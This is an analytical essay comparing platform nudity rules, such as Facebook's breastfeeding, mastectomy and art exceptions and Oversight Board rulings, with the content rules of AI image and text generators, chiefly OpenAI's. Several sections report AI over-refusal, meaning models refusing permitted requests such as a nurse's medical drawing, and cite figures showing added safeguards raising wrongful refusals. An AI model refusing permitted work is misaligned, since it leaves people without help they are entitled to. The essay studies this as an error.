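# What platform nudity disputes predict for the rules of generative AI models

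## How nudity rules work on platforms and in AI models

A nudity policy is a social media platform's rule on which images of naked or partly naked people its users may post. AP reported that Facebook banned nudity from its beginnings as a college photo directory and loosened the ban over the years with exceptions for breastfeeding, mastectomy scars and childbirth. Many disputes since then have concerned images that the platform removed even though an exception in its public rule covered them.

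Developers of generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or video on request, now write rules similar to those of platforms. Model rules are the rules a developer publishes on what its models should and should not produce. They include usage policies, which limit what people may do with a product, and behaviour specifications, which describe how the model should respond. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes both. A platform judges images that other people have made, while a developer decides what its own program will make, but the two systems are similar enough to compare part by part.

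### A photograph on Instagram

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram for "Pink October", an international breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Instagram removed the post, and the dispute ended in a published Oversight Board ruling, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

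The post complied with the public Community Standards that Facebook (now Meta) applied to its subsidiary Instagram. Those standards barred uncovered female nipples except in certain contexts, including breast cancer awareness. Instagram also had its own shorter Community Guidelines, which mentioned breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but not breast cancer awareness. When the company removed the post, it quoted these guidelines to the user, implying that the post had broken the rules.

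Reviewers apply a platform's public rule by following detailed internal guidance, which is usually unpublished and covers questions such as what counts as a close-up or as sexual touching. Some of this detail now appears in the public text. Meta's current rule, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, defines the squeezing of a breast by the curve of the fingers and the marks they leave. Under the same rule, Meta puts some permitted images behind a warning label, shows others only to adults, and applies both restrictions to a few. Today the Brazilian picture would probably stay up behind a label.

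In October 2020, a classifier removed the post, so no reviewer consulted any guidance. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here allowed and not allowed, and Facebook had trained this one to find nudity in photographs. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether an item breaks a rule. A separate system then uses the prediction to delete the item, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The model also learns from the reviewers' decisions.

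The classifier correctly detected the nipples but missed the words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese, at the top left of the picture, which brought the photographs under the exception. The removal was a false positive, which means that a classifier or reviewer wrongly treats an allowed item as banned. AP's reporters had noticed the same weakness. They wrote that Facebook's systems worked better on nudity than on hate speech because a nipple is easy to recognise, but that even people find it hard to decide whether it is art, pornography or protest.

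Removal without a human decision was not unusual by then. Two months earlier, Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) had described the company's move away from waiting for users to report posts and towards automated detection. Meta's *Detecting violations* now says that the company has more than 15,000 reviewers and that its technology removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it.

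Repeated review does not guarantee a correct decision. B&T's *Facebook Instagram told to overhaul nudity policy to respect trans rights* covers two posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The pictures showed them bare-chested with their nipples covered, and the captions discussed transgender healthcare. After automated alerts, user reports and several rounds of review, Instagram removed both posts because it believed they solicited sex.

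Ordinary reviewers can also escalate hard cases, which means passing them to a specialist team with more discretion. That team can grant an allowance, which is permission for one item, or one kind of item, that breaks the written rule. (Meta calls its written exceptions "allowances", which blurs the difference.) Satire is a borderline case. Meta's rule has a clause for satirical content that would otherwise violate it, but the company says it needs further information or context to apply that clause.

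The Brazilian user then appealed to Facebook. The company had said publicly that the pandemic had reduced its review capacity, that it could not always offer appeals, and that a person would not review every appeal it accepted. The appeal did not restore the post, so the user applied to the Oversight Board. Facebook noticed its mistake only after the Board chose the case. It restored the post in early December, more than a month after Pink October ended.

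### What the Oversight Board can order

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's content decisions and is independent of the company, which funds it through an irrevocable trust. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a user must first exhaust Meta's own appeals and then has 15 days to apply. A committee of members picks the cases it considers important, so most applicants have no assurance of being heard, and a panel of five decides each ordinary case. The committee has up to 90 days to choose a case, and the Board aims to decide it within another 90. Meta then has a week to act, so an ordinary case can last half a year. Urgent cases take at most 30 days.

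The Board's decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days. It must also look for identical content in parallel contexts and treat it the same way, if Meta determines that it has the technical and operational capacity to do so. Meta may reject the Board's policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly within sixty days.

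Nearly all the important measures in the breast cancer case were recommendations, which Facebook was free to decline. The binding part of the decision only required Facebook to leave up a post it had already restored. To address the causes of the error, the Oversight Board recommended that the company improve its detection of text laid over images, tell users when automation had acted against them, let them appeal to a human, regularly audit a sample of automated removals, and correct Instagram's guidelines.

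Facebook had argued that the Board should drop the case because the two sides no longer disagreed about the post. The Board refused. If the company could end a case by correcting whichever mistake the Board had pointed out, the Board would become one more stage of Facebook's internal appeals. The Board now has a type of ruling for cases in which Meta changes its mind after the Board has selected them. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* calls this a summary decision.

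### A request to an AI model

Suppose a nurse asks ChatGPT to draw the same symptoms, on a bare breast, for a clinic leaflet. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's behaviour specification, the *Model Spec* (2025), only sexual content involving minors is off limits in every circumstance. The model should also not produce erotica, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and other fitting contexts. This rule starts from the character of the content, whereas Meta starts from visible body parts and then lists the contexts that excuse them. A visible nipple therefore does not by itself make an image erotica under OpenAI's rule. The nurse's drawing is not erotica, and even if it were, its medical purpose would allow it.

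If ChatGPT declined anyway, that would be an over-refusal, which is when an AI model refuses a request that its own rules permit. An over-refusal is like a platform's false positive, and OpenAI counts it as an error. In one example in the specification, a user asks in blunt words what happens during intercourse. OpenAI marks a factual answer as correct and a refusal to generate "erotic content" as a violation.

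OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the specification leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so AI models, like platforms, have internal guidance in addition to their published rules. OpenAI also has to train its models to follow the specification, and it acknowledges that they don't always do so. It writes the specification up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it never covers every situation that users bring.

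This leaves room for enforcement drift, a change in what a company removes or refuses while the written rule stays the same. A newly trained model might refuse to help the nurse under the same rules that the previous model had followed when it helped. Enforcement can drift on platforms too. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta described a gradual move to more advanced AI enforcement and stressed that the Community Standards would not change, only the way it enforces them.

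Filters surround the trained model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety report from April 2026, classifiers check a request before it reaches the image generator and refuse it if they find a violation. The September report for a later version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, describes a second AI model that OpenAI has trained to reason about intent and policy. After the first check, this model monitors all the text and any pictures that go into the generator, then inspects the finished image before the user sees it. The nurse's request could therefore fail because of its wording, a reference photograph she had uploaded, or the finished drawing.

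Extra layers of safeguards can reduce violations but also block more acceptable requests, as OpenAI (2025) found in the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, its report on an earlier image generator. Outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. With filters on the request and the output alone, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding violations and 0.941 for avoiding over-refusal. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals, the first score rose to 0.971 and the second fell to 0.856. Read as error rates, violations fell from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent, while wrongful refusals rose much more, from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. The conversations were adversarial and ranged beyond nudity, so these figures don't show how often the system would refuse an ordinary request, such as one from a nurse making a leaflet.

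Our nurse may also be using a hospital's app instead of ChatGPT. The hospital is then an operator, a business or developer that builds a product on an AI company's model and can change some of its settings. OpenAI divides its rules into defaults, which operators and users may override, and hard rules, which they may not. The restriction on erotica is a hard rule. Operators can ask for lighter filtering of images, but their requests may still be blocked. In a forum post entitled *API Issue*, a developer who had set moderation to "low" complained of requesting six images and getting only an error from the safety system. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the lower setting leaves a filter in place. The safeguards can also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes applying those for the company's video generator more strictly to anyone who may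 be under 18.

After a refusal, the nurse can reword the request. She can also write to OpenAI's help centre, as the error message in the forum post suggests. The Oversight Board cannot help her because its powers extend only to Meta. Quartz (2026) reported that the Board has sought to work with AI companies, but that would require changes to its governing documents, and Meta has not moved forward with them.

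If she gets her drawing and posts it on Instagram, it then falls under Meta's nudity policy, which covers AI-generated images whether or not they look like photographs. This approach is common. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content, most often by extending their existing content rules to it.

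### Why companies restrict nudity

Meta's first stated reason for restricting nudity is that some users may be sensitive to it, particularly because of their cultural background or age. This concern for the audience explains the labels and age limits. It applies less to AI models, because the user has normally asked for the picture, although they may show it to others.

Companies also cite the protection of minors, who may be the viewers or the people in the image. OpenAI's outright ban covers minors in the image. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced a separate set of principles for young users in December 2025. Meta has a separate standard for child nudity.

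The remaining reason is that consensual images are hard to tell from non-consensual ones. Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement, including images made with AI. A photograph that a woman posted of herself may look exactly like one that a former partner stole from her, and a reviewer cannot ask her which it is. Meta therefore removes sexual imagery by default. OpenAI, while exploring whether to permit erotica for adults, has promised a hard line against sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and revenge porn.

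The Oversight Board agreed that Facebook should keep out non-consensual and underage images, but objected to over-enforcing the nudity policy to do so. Facebook already banned those images under separate standards, to which the exceptions for adult nudity did not apply, and the Board argued that it should enforce those standards instead. The argument is convincing for the Brazilian post, because its purpose was clear from the picture and nothing in it suggested a lack of consent. It is weaker for a sexual photograph with no caption or history, because the separate standards give a reviewer no more to go on than the nudity policy does.

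### Nudity or hosting

Several things went wrong with the Brazilian post, for different reasons. The rule made permission depend on the picture's purpose, but the classifier looked for body parts. Any company that allows nudity for some purposes and not others, as both OpenAI and Meta do, has to judge purpose somehow. Other difficulties came from running a platform: strangers posted in huge numbers, viewers had not asked to see the posts, and nobody could check whether the people photographed had consented. A developer whose model draws an invented body for one person avoids much of that, at least until a user uploads a photograph of a real person. The platform record is useful as a forecast only to the extent that we can separate the failures caused by nudity rules themselves, which should recur in AI models, from those caused by hosting other people's posts.

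## How platforms added exceptions for breastfeeding, surgery, art and health

Facebook's nudity policy initially ignored the purpose of a picture. At the end of 2008 its terms prohibited anything "obscene, pornographic or sexually explicit", and reviewers removed photographs that showed a woman's nipple or areola. "It doesn't matter the context," spokesman Barry Schnitt said in a report carried by ABC7 New York. He accepted that nudity often isn't obscene, but said Facebook couldn't practically convene a panel to decide each case.

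According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*, which draws on an episode of the radio programme Radiolab, twelve people at Facebook had to define what "no nudity" meant. They listed genitals first and female breasts next, and then had to decide how much of a breast counted. They settled on the nipple, which reviewers could check for quickly, but this meant reviewers had to treat a photograph of a nursing mother like any other picture of a bare breast.

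### Breastfeeding

Kelli Roman, a 23-year-old mother in California, found that a photograph of her nursing had disappeared from Facebook. The company answered her questions with form emails. She started a group called "Hey, Facebook, breastfeeding is not obscene!", which had more than 97,600 members by the time of Schnitt's remarks. One member, Stephanie Muir of Ottawa, organised a "virtual nurse-in" in which more than 11,000 people changed their profile pictures to images of breastfeeding. On the Saturday after Christmas, about ten women also nursed their babies outside Facebook's headquarters in Palo Alto. The blogging network LiveJournal had already exempted nursing from its own ban after hearing from users and an advisory board.

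Facebook relaxed its restrictions in stages. By 2012 it was telling users that the vast majority of breastfeeding photographs complied with its rules, but that those showing an exposed breast "not being used for feeding" did not. Techdirt recounts that reviewers also took down pictures of babies who had fallen asleep after a feed, because the baby's head no longer hid the nipple. Each unexpected case like this led the team to add to its unpublished definitions, including a definition of who counted as an infant.

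In 2014 Facebook lifted the nipple ban for nursing mothers without announcing it. Two weeks later, a campaigner who had spent a year pressing the company on its treatment of women described the change in HuffPost. A Facebook spokesman, Matt Steinfeld, told her that women could now share photographs of active breastfeeding even if their breasts were fully exposed. Another spokesperson said Facebook had changed how it reviewed nudity reports so that reviewers could better examine a photograph's context. Six years earlier the company had said that context made no difference. Instagram, which Facebook owned, also dropped its ban on fully exposed breasts when the child was not actively nursing, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook and Instagram open up to breast-feeding and post-mastectomy photos*. A few months later people protested again because Facebook had removed more breastfeeding photographs.

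The same sequence recurs in later disputes. A company bans nudity broadly, then removes a picture that many people consider harmless. A campaign forms against the removal. The company writes a narrow exception, and the next dispute is about a picture just outside it. If nudity rules generally develop this way, AI developers should expect the same. The breastfeeding dispute alone can't show that the pattern is general, because the sequence is partly a description of that dispute.

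### Mastectomy photographs

Facebook had removed some of photographer David Jay's portraits of young breast cancer survivors, a series called the SCAR Project. After the actress Angelina Jolie revealed in May 2013 that she had undergone a preventive double mastectomy, Jay posted some of the banned pictures again. According to Time's *Facebook Is Officially OK With (Some) Mastectomy Photos*, Facebook removed them again and temporarily stopped him from posting pictures to the project's page. A New York woman with advanced breast cancer, who used the name Scorchy Barrington, read his note about it and started a petition, *Facebook: Stop censoring photos of men and women who have undergone mastectomies*. It cited Facebook's supportive words about breastfeeding as a precedent and attracted 21,418 supporters.

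On 12 June Facebook announced that it would allow photographs of mastectomy scars. Romano's *20,000 people convinced Facebook to officially embrace mastectomy photos* reproduces the new FAQ entry, which acknowledged that such pictures could raise awareness and support patients. Photographs with fully exposed breasts, "particularly if they're unaffected by surgery", still broke the rules. A woman who had lost one breast could show the scar, but Facebook might remove the photograph if her other breast was visible. This limit was the new boundary that the sequence predicts. Facebook dropped it about a year later, in 2014, along with the limit on breastfeeding photographs.

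In a 2013 statement quoted at length in ABC News' *Facebook Allows Mastectomy Photos, Not Nudity* (2013), Facebook said that it had "long allowed" mastectomy photographs and sometimes removed them by mistake. After hearing from the company, Barrington told VentureBeat that its representatives supported the SCAR Project, but that confusion inside and outside Facebook was leading employees to remove pictures they should have left up. Romano concluded that the policy had hardly changed. If so, the permission predated the petition, which obtained a written promise and more careful reviewing. Outsiders could not check this, because Facebook had not published the guidance its reviewers followed. Facebook repeatedly removed Jay's photographs, so any unwritten permission gave him little protection.

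Later disputes about mastectomy photographs were of two kinds, and a better-worded exception would have settled only one of them. In January 2016, in *Stop Enabling Censorship of Mastectomy Photos*, Jensen and Bartosiewicz-Hamilton (2016), two founders of support groups, thanked Facebook for the 2013 change but complained about how it handled reports. Strangers kept reporting their photographs anonymously. Facebook would find that a picture complied, but after enough reports it would shut the account anyway. They asked to be able to block the people reporting them and for a limit on how many reports one person could make. Nobody disagreed about which photographs were allowed, so changing the exception would not have helped.

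The other kind of dispute was about what the exceptions covered. Breast Cancer Network Australia and a bakery chain tried to run advertisements showing ten topless survivors holding cupcakes to their chests. Facebook rejected them because they didn't educate people about the disease or teach women how to examine themselves. It also said it held advertisements to a higher standard because users could block a page but not an advertisement. Meta still has a separate, stricter nudity rule for advertisers.

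Mastectomy photographs therefore support the sequence fairly well, if "a narrow exception" can mean an existing practice that the company later writes down. The Brazilian post of 2020 is more like the 2016 complaint than the Australian one, because the exception already covered the picture.

### The March 2015 standards and the Courbet lawsuit

On 16 March 2015 Facebook replaced its Community Standards, which had stayed largely the same since at least 2011, according to Social Media Collective's *Facebook’s improved “Community Standards” still can’t resolve the central paradox* (2015). The new rules banned photographs that showed genitals or focused on fully exposed buttocks, and restricted "some images of female breasts if they include the nipple". Facebook promised always to allow photographs of active breastfeeding and mastectomy scars. It also allowed photographs of paintings, sculptures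 and other art showing nude figures.

Quartz's *Facebook redefines nudity to exclude breastfeeding shots* reported that Facebook's executives wrote that their policies were "not changing" and that they only wanted to explain them more clearly. This is credible for breastfeeding and mastectomy, since the company had made those changes the year before. It is less credible for art, because the campaigner writing in HuffPost in 2014 had listed toplessness in art and in political protest among the things Facebook still banned.

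A French lawsuit may explain the art exception. In February 2011 Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a primary schoolteacher, posted a photograph of Gustave Courbet's 1866 painting "L'Origine du monde" on Facebook. The painting shows the torso and genitals of a woman lying on a bed. Facebook closed his account a few hours later, and he sued for €20,000, the return of the account and an explanation.

The parties spent years arguing about where the plaintiff could sue. Facebook maintained that only Californian law applied to it, until a Paris appeal court ruled in February 2016 that French courts could hear the case. Facebook had already published its art exception in March 2015, the month of an earlier Paris ruling in the same suit. *Facebook now likes nudity* (Harris, 2015) reports that Facebook officials declined to say whether the two were connected.

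When the court heard the merits of the case in February 2018, Facebook's lawyers avoided the subject of art. They called it a "mere case of contractual termination", pointed out that Durand had broken the rules by using a pseudonym, and said he had no evidence that the painting had led to the closure. His lawyer complained of "legal quibbles" (Stapley-Brown, 2018, *Paris court hears arguments in Facebook censorship case*).

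On 15 March 2018, the court found Facebook at fault for closing the account without reasonable notice or an explanation. According to *L’Origine du monde et le devenir de l’art sur un réseau social*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the judges treated the clause permitting this as unfair under French consumer law. But they found that Durand had not proved a link between the painting and the closure. They refused him damages because he had opened another account the same day, later reposted the painting there without trouble, and couldn't show that he had lost his contacts. They did not decide whether a social network may censor a work of art.

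Durand's lawyer promised to continue the case, but the two sides settled in August 2019. Facebook agreed to donate an undisclosed sum to Le Mur, a street art association in Paris. *After an Eight-Year Legal Battle, Facebook Ends Its Dispute* (Artnet News) reported that both sides would donate, but *Long-running Facebook battle over censored Courbet painting gets happy ending* (Harris, 2019) said it was unclear whether Durand had done so.

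Durand's case is weaker evidence for the sequence than the mastectomy case. The events came in the right order, with a ban, a closed account, a public fight and then an exception. But Facebook never acknowledged a connection between the fight and the exception, and the court wasn't satisfied that the painting had caused the closure. The suit may have helped to bring about the exception, or Facebook may have written it for other reasons, such as complaints from other artists. Durand did win on procedure, as the court held that Facebook owed a French user notice and reasons.

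The last step of the sequence is easier to confirm. *What Facebook's policy on nudity means in practice* (Associated Press, 2016) reports that the critic Jerry Saltz lost his account after posting graphic medieval art, and that a New York gallery lost its account over an image of an artist sitting topless on a toilet. *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet 'censorship' case* (Stapley-Brown, 2018) notes that Facebook's algorithms flagged the 30,000-year-old Venus of Willendorf two years later. The Venus is clearly a sculpture, so flagging it was an error in applying the exception. The gallery's image was harder to judge because it showed a living person.

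### Why photographs and digital images stayed outside the art exception

The 2015 exception covers photographs of artworks but not photographs that are themselves artworks, however famous the photographer. A museum may post a photograph of Courbet's painting, but an artist who photographs a model in the same pose may not post that photograph.

Meta removes sexual imagery by default because of concerns about consent and age. Those concerns better explain why paintings and photographs are treated differently, since a nineteenth-century painting seldom raises doubts about either. The audience's sensitivity can't explain the difference, because a Courbet painting shows as much as a photograph would.

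Concern about consent also helps explain why some campaigns have failed. The National Coalition Against Censorship, an American advocacy group, asked Facebook to reconsider its ban on photographic nudity, but the company has never written a general exception for art photography. AP quoted the group's programme director and the photographer Spencer Tunick supporting the change.

Pictures of peoples who customarily go bare-chested have caused similar disputes. In 2013 Facebook suspended a user for 30 days after she posted photographs from a trip to Namibia, and her angry response spread widely on Tumblr. Indoni, a South African women's heritage group, later protested outside the offices of Facebook and Google against what it called imperialist censorship.

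Facebook (2019) published notes of an April 2019 meeting at which staff considered an exception for "cultural nudity". Their examples included a Sebastião Salgado photograph of naked indigenous people that a newspaper had used, and a picture of an Indian politician meeting naked Jain monks. They wanted a definition that might allow ice bathing in Finland but would exclude sunbathing in Florida. One participant doubted that anyone could define the category, and another asked about consent. Staff did not adopt the proposal at the meeting.

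Six years later, the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) recommended that Meta publish an exception for such images, which its specialists were already permitting case by case. The copy of the rule from 24 November 2026 still contains no such exception, so in this case the campaign had not led to a published one. Breastfeeding campaigners usually posted pictures of themselves, which made consent fairly easy to assume. Consent was harder to assume for the tourist's photographs of other people in Namibia.

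In 2015 Facebook excluded digital art from its exception for art. It restricted digitally created nudity unless the user posted it for educational, humorous or satirical purposes, and Vice called the exclusion "unexplainable weirdness". An invented figure can't consent or refuse, so the argument from consent applies only to digital images that look real. Meta seems to have tried that distinction for a while. One version of its rule focused on photorealistic images and treated doubtful cases as photorealistic. The company later abandoned the test, which spared reviewers a difficult judgement but left digital artists worse off than painters.

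Meta's art exception depends on how an image was made, and everything an image generator produces is digital. A photograph of a nude oil painting may stay on Instagram, but an AI imitation of the same painting falls under the stricter rule for digital images. A developer that copied Meta's categories would therefore have no art exception for images its own model generates.

### Birth, protest, medicine and war

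In June 2017, Snopes checked a rumour that Facebook had lifted its nipple ban and found that the nudity paragraph in its rules had not changed since 2015. Facebook added more exceptions soon afterwards. The oldest version in Meta's public change log, from about 2018, permits female nipples in images of birth and its aftermath, breast cancer awareness, gender confirmation surgery and protest, but bans genitals in every context. The next version also permits genitals in images of birth, gender confirmation surgery and self-examination to detect disease.

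Katie Vigos, a nurse in Los Angeles, ran an Instagram page about childbirth, and Instagram often removed its pictures. At the end of 2017 she started a petition to allow uncensored images of birth, and more than 23,000 people signed, according to Babyology's *Instagram and Facebook update policies to allow photos of uncensored birth*. On 11 May 2018, after months of talks with the company, she announced that Instagram and Facebook would both allow such images.

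Facebook's account of the same change doesn't mention Vigos. Kim Malfacini, the product policy manager who oversaw how the company developed its standards, told AP that reviewers had begun to see pictures and videos that women shared of their own deliveries, and that Facebook then made an exception for them. This is compatible with Vigos's account, since in Motherly's *Uncensored birth* she credits people at Instagram, especially women and mothers on the staff, with fighting alongside her for years. Her petition may have helped most by supporting employees who already agreed with her.

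Other exceptions are harder to attribute to a campaign. Activists had complained about the ban on topless protest since at least 2014, but no single removal seems to have forced Facebook to allow it. Facebook also seems to have added the exception for gender confirmation surgery without a petition like Barrington's or Vigos's. The same early version of the rule exempts implied sexual activity in advertisements and recognised fiction, which probably helped film companies more than activists. Meta later exempted nudity in images of famine, genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. This exemption recalls the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm, which Facebook removed in 2016, but she was a child and the exemption covers adults.

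Meta was similarly quiet about the medical change of 13 June 2022. *Meta allows more nudity in a medical context* (Saliou, 2022) reported that Facebook and Instagram had begun to accept visible genitals and stimulated female nipples in posts about medicine or health. Genitals already had a health exception, so only the exception for stimulated nipples was new. This is useful because a woman demonstrating a breast self-examination may have to touch her nipple. Saliou suggested that Meta may have been responding to criticism for repeatedly removing breast cancer prevention campaigns between 2014 and 2021. Around the same time, Meta described several policy edits as clarifications, and one batch as a record of how it already enforced the policy.

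These cases suggest that the sequence is not a general law. A company can also find a gap in its rule by checking what its reviewers remove or by listening to its staff, and fill the gap before many outsiders notice. AI developers could do the same with records of the requests their models refuse. They may have to, because a refusal usually happens in private and leaves no banned photograph for campaigners to circulate.

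### The rewrite of May 2025

Until 2025, Meta had mostly widened its exceptions. On 14 May that year, it rewrote the rule to cover "visible" rather than "uncovered" female nipples and added restrictions on what users under 18 could see. Meta said in the change log that it would remove more content for everyone.

Meta kept all of its established exceptions but narrowed several. It now labels mastectomy photographs, which previously needed no label. It hides art from minors if nudity is the focus of the image, and does the same with nudity in pictures of famine and war crimes. It also raised the age limit for near nudity from 16 to 18. A later update kept the label on images of gender confirmation surgery and also limited them to adults. The rules for breastfeeding and protest did not change. The table lists the main categories in the November 2026 copy of Meta's published rule.

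| Treatment | Images |
|---|---|
| Allowed for everyone, no label | Female nipples in breastfeeding or an act of protest |
| Allowed with a label | Female nipples in a medical or health context, including mastectomy; genitals, anuses and close-ups of buttocks in a medical or health context, such as birth or self-examination |
| Allowed for adults only | Near nudity, such as a naked body behind an opaque object; images that focus on the crotch, buttocks or female breasts; most real-world art showing sexual activity; implied sexual activity in recognised fiction |
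| Allowed for adults only, with a label | Gender confirmation surgery; real-world art in which nudity is the focus; nudity in the context of famine, genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity; some satire |
| Removed | Other photographs and digital images of visible genitals, anuses, close-ups of buttocks or female nipples |

Under the 2008 rule, reviewers checked only whether a nipple was visible. Under the current rule, a visible nipple can lead to any of four outcomes, depending on why the person posted it and whether the picture is a photograph or a painting. Labels and age limits let Meta tighten the rule without removing any group's exception. The sequence has no step for this kind of tightening. Women can share mastectomy photographs less freely today than in early 2025, although the exception that Barrington's supporters won still exists.

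### YouTube, TikTok and X

X, formerly Twitter, allows adult content as a general rule, not as an exception. It had tolerated pornography informally for years, and in mid-2024 it published a rule permitting adult content "as long as it is consensually produced and distributed" (quoted in Deseret News, 2024). According to BetaNews' *Ex-Twitter X goes XXX with relaxation of adult content rules*, users may post female nipples, genitals and explicit sex with a warning label, though not in profile pictures or banners. X said it would block the material for users under 18 and for adults who prefer not to see it. The rule also covers AI-generated images.

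A platform that allows nudity by default, as X does, doesn't need to list exceptions for breastfeeding, surgery or art. People don't have to show a worthy purpose for posting, so there are few disputes about whether a picture is educational enough. But X's rule depends on consent, which is also hard to judge, because neither X's reviewers nor Meta's can see it in a photograph. X's mistakes put the people in the pictures at greater risk than the people who post them.

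YouTube's and TikTok's policies are closer to Meta's than to X's. Euronews (2024) contrasted them with X's decision and quoted Brooke Erin Duffy, a communication scholar at Cornell University, who thought X was courting artists and other creators whom restrictive platforms had marginalised. On the restrictive platforms, someone with a good reason to show a nude body still depends on an exception.

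Platforms can also remove these exceptions. Pinterest used to permit nudity in paintings and sculptures and in scientific and historical contexts, along with content about breastfeeding and mastectomies. In June 2025 it deleted the paragraph listing these exceptions from its American guidelines and began to treat all nudity like pornography (Schneider, 2025, *Pinterest bans all nudity in the US*). When Schneider wrote, Pinterest's guidelines in European languages still contained the exceptions, so a mastectomy photograph banned under the American guidelines was allowed under the French ones. Tumblr had made a similar change in 2018, when it banned most adult content.

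## What AI developers' rules say about nudity and how they have changed

OpenAI's first rules for an image generator were broader than Facebook's original ban on nudity. The company previewed DALL·E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions, to a small group of trusted users and opened it as a beta in July 2022. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no*, DALL·E 2's content policy began by telling users not to attempt to "create, upload, or share images that are not G-rated". (G is the American film rating for audiences of all ages.) The policy barred both nudity and images about disease and treatment, so a nurse who asked for a drawing of breast cancer symptoms would have broken both rules.

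OpenAI has rewritten its rules several times since then and keeps dated versions of its Model Spec online, so outsiders can compare the wording. Google, Anthropic, xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI write their own rules, which may have developed differently.

### The "G-rated" policy

OpenAI began enforcing the policy before it trained the model. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after filtering out violent and sexual ones. Once the model was running, OpenAI also filtered prompts and uploaded images, and used automated and human monitoring to catch misuse.

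Filtering the training data can make an exception harder to add later. Facebook could allow breastfeeding photographs by giving its reviewers a new instruction. A developer can rewrite its policy just as quickly, but a model trained without a certain kind of picture may draw it badly until the developer retrains it. OpenAI aimed its filter at sexual images, so photographs of surgery or childbirth would have stayed in the training data only if the filter could distinguish them from sexual ones.

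OpenAI wrote the policy for its users, much as a platform writes standards for the people who post on it. It told them not to "attempt" a forbidden image, so they could break the policy just by asking for one. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) analysed a first-hand experience of DALL·E 2's moderation in July 2022, along with similar episodes on Twitter and Pinterest. Grimm called OpenAI's moderation "exhaustively punitive" and found that all three companies threatened users with suspension. One user's experience can't show how OpenAI treated most people, but the threat is consistent with a policy under which the request itself was misconduct.

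Users could also find it hard to tell what they had done wrong. The Mozilla Foundation writer asked for a picture of DALL·E 2's "feelings for environmental degradation" and learned only that the request might not follow the content policy.

OpenAI released the next version of its image generator, DALL·E 3, in 2023. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that early versions of the system produced harmful images that broke OpenAI's content policy "in a few edge cases", such as nudity in a medical context. OpenAI used such images to improve the system, presumably so that it would produce fewer of them. OpenAI therefore counted the medical image itself as the error, whereas Instagram's error in removing the Brazilian breast cancer post in 2020 was that its classifier missed an exception. By 2023, Facebook had publicly allowed photographs of mastectomy scars for ten years.

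### From nudity to erotica

Unlike the DALL·E 2 policy, which restricted what users could do, the Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how the model should behave. A user who asks for something the model shouldn't produce will normally just get a refusal, although OpenAI can act against accounts under its separate usage policies.

The first version of the spec said the model should not serve "Not Safe For Work" content. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the definition, which covered anything that "would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting". Such content might include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The definition did not mention nudity or any exceptions.

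The workplace test allowed some of what an explicit exception would have allowed. Doctors discuss breasts at work, and art teachers discuss nude models, so an AI model could treat both subjects as professional. But the definition didn't specify which workplace to use as the standard, and a drawing of childbirth that is ordinary in a maternity ward would startle people in a bank.

In February 2025 OpenAI replaced this test with a rule that it kept almost word for word in the October version. The rule bars erotica, extreme gore and scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" that justify such material. The sentence introducing that part of the spec also gives educational and medical contexts as examples. The rule covers text, audio and images.

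OpenAI classes erotica as "sensitive content", for which the purpose of a request matters. It classes instructions for making weapons as "restricted content", which an informational or historical purpose does not excuse. The model may still translate, summarise or classify either kind of material if the user supplies it, because translating a text that someone already has poses little added danger. For example, a hospital translator could paste in a patient's explicit statement and ask for it in German. Platforms don't need this exception because they aren't asked to produce anything.

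The change in what OpenAI bans matters more than the contexts it added. Facebook kept its ban on visible nipples and wrote exceptions to it, whereas OpenAI replaced its ban on nudity with a ban on erotica. The new rule has no exceptions for pictures of breastfeeding or mastectomy and needs none, because they aren't erotica. The DALL·E 2 policy would have needed an exception for each.

No single refused picture seems to have prompted the revision. OpenAI recorded that many users and developers had responded to the first spec by supporting a "grown-up mode", and said that it was exploring how to let adults generate erotica, which the new rule still barred. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that the revision drew on the company's experience of applying the first version. A year later, in its account of how it writes the spec, OpenAI listed public feedback, problems found in its own testing,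 changes in safety policy, and new products as the usual reasons for an update. This process is more like Facebook's quiet addition of medical exceptions than the protests over breastfeeding.

OpenAI also released the February text into the public domain, so any developer may copy its wording. A developer that did so would have the named contexts from the start, without going through the disputes that produced Meta's.

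### Edits to the rule in 2025

By October 2025 OpenAI had changed "creative" to "artistic" in the list of contexts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention this edit in their summaries of the September and October updates, although the October entry refers to minor copy edits and clarifications. "Artistic" sounds narrower, since fan fiction is clearly creative but its writer might have to argue that it is art.

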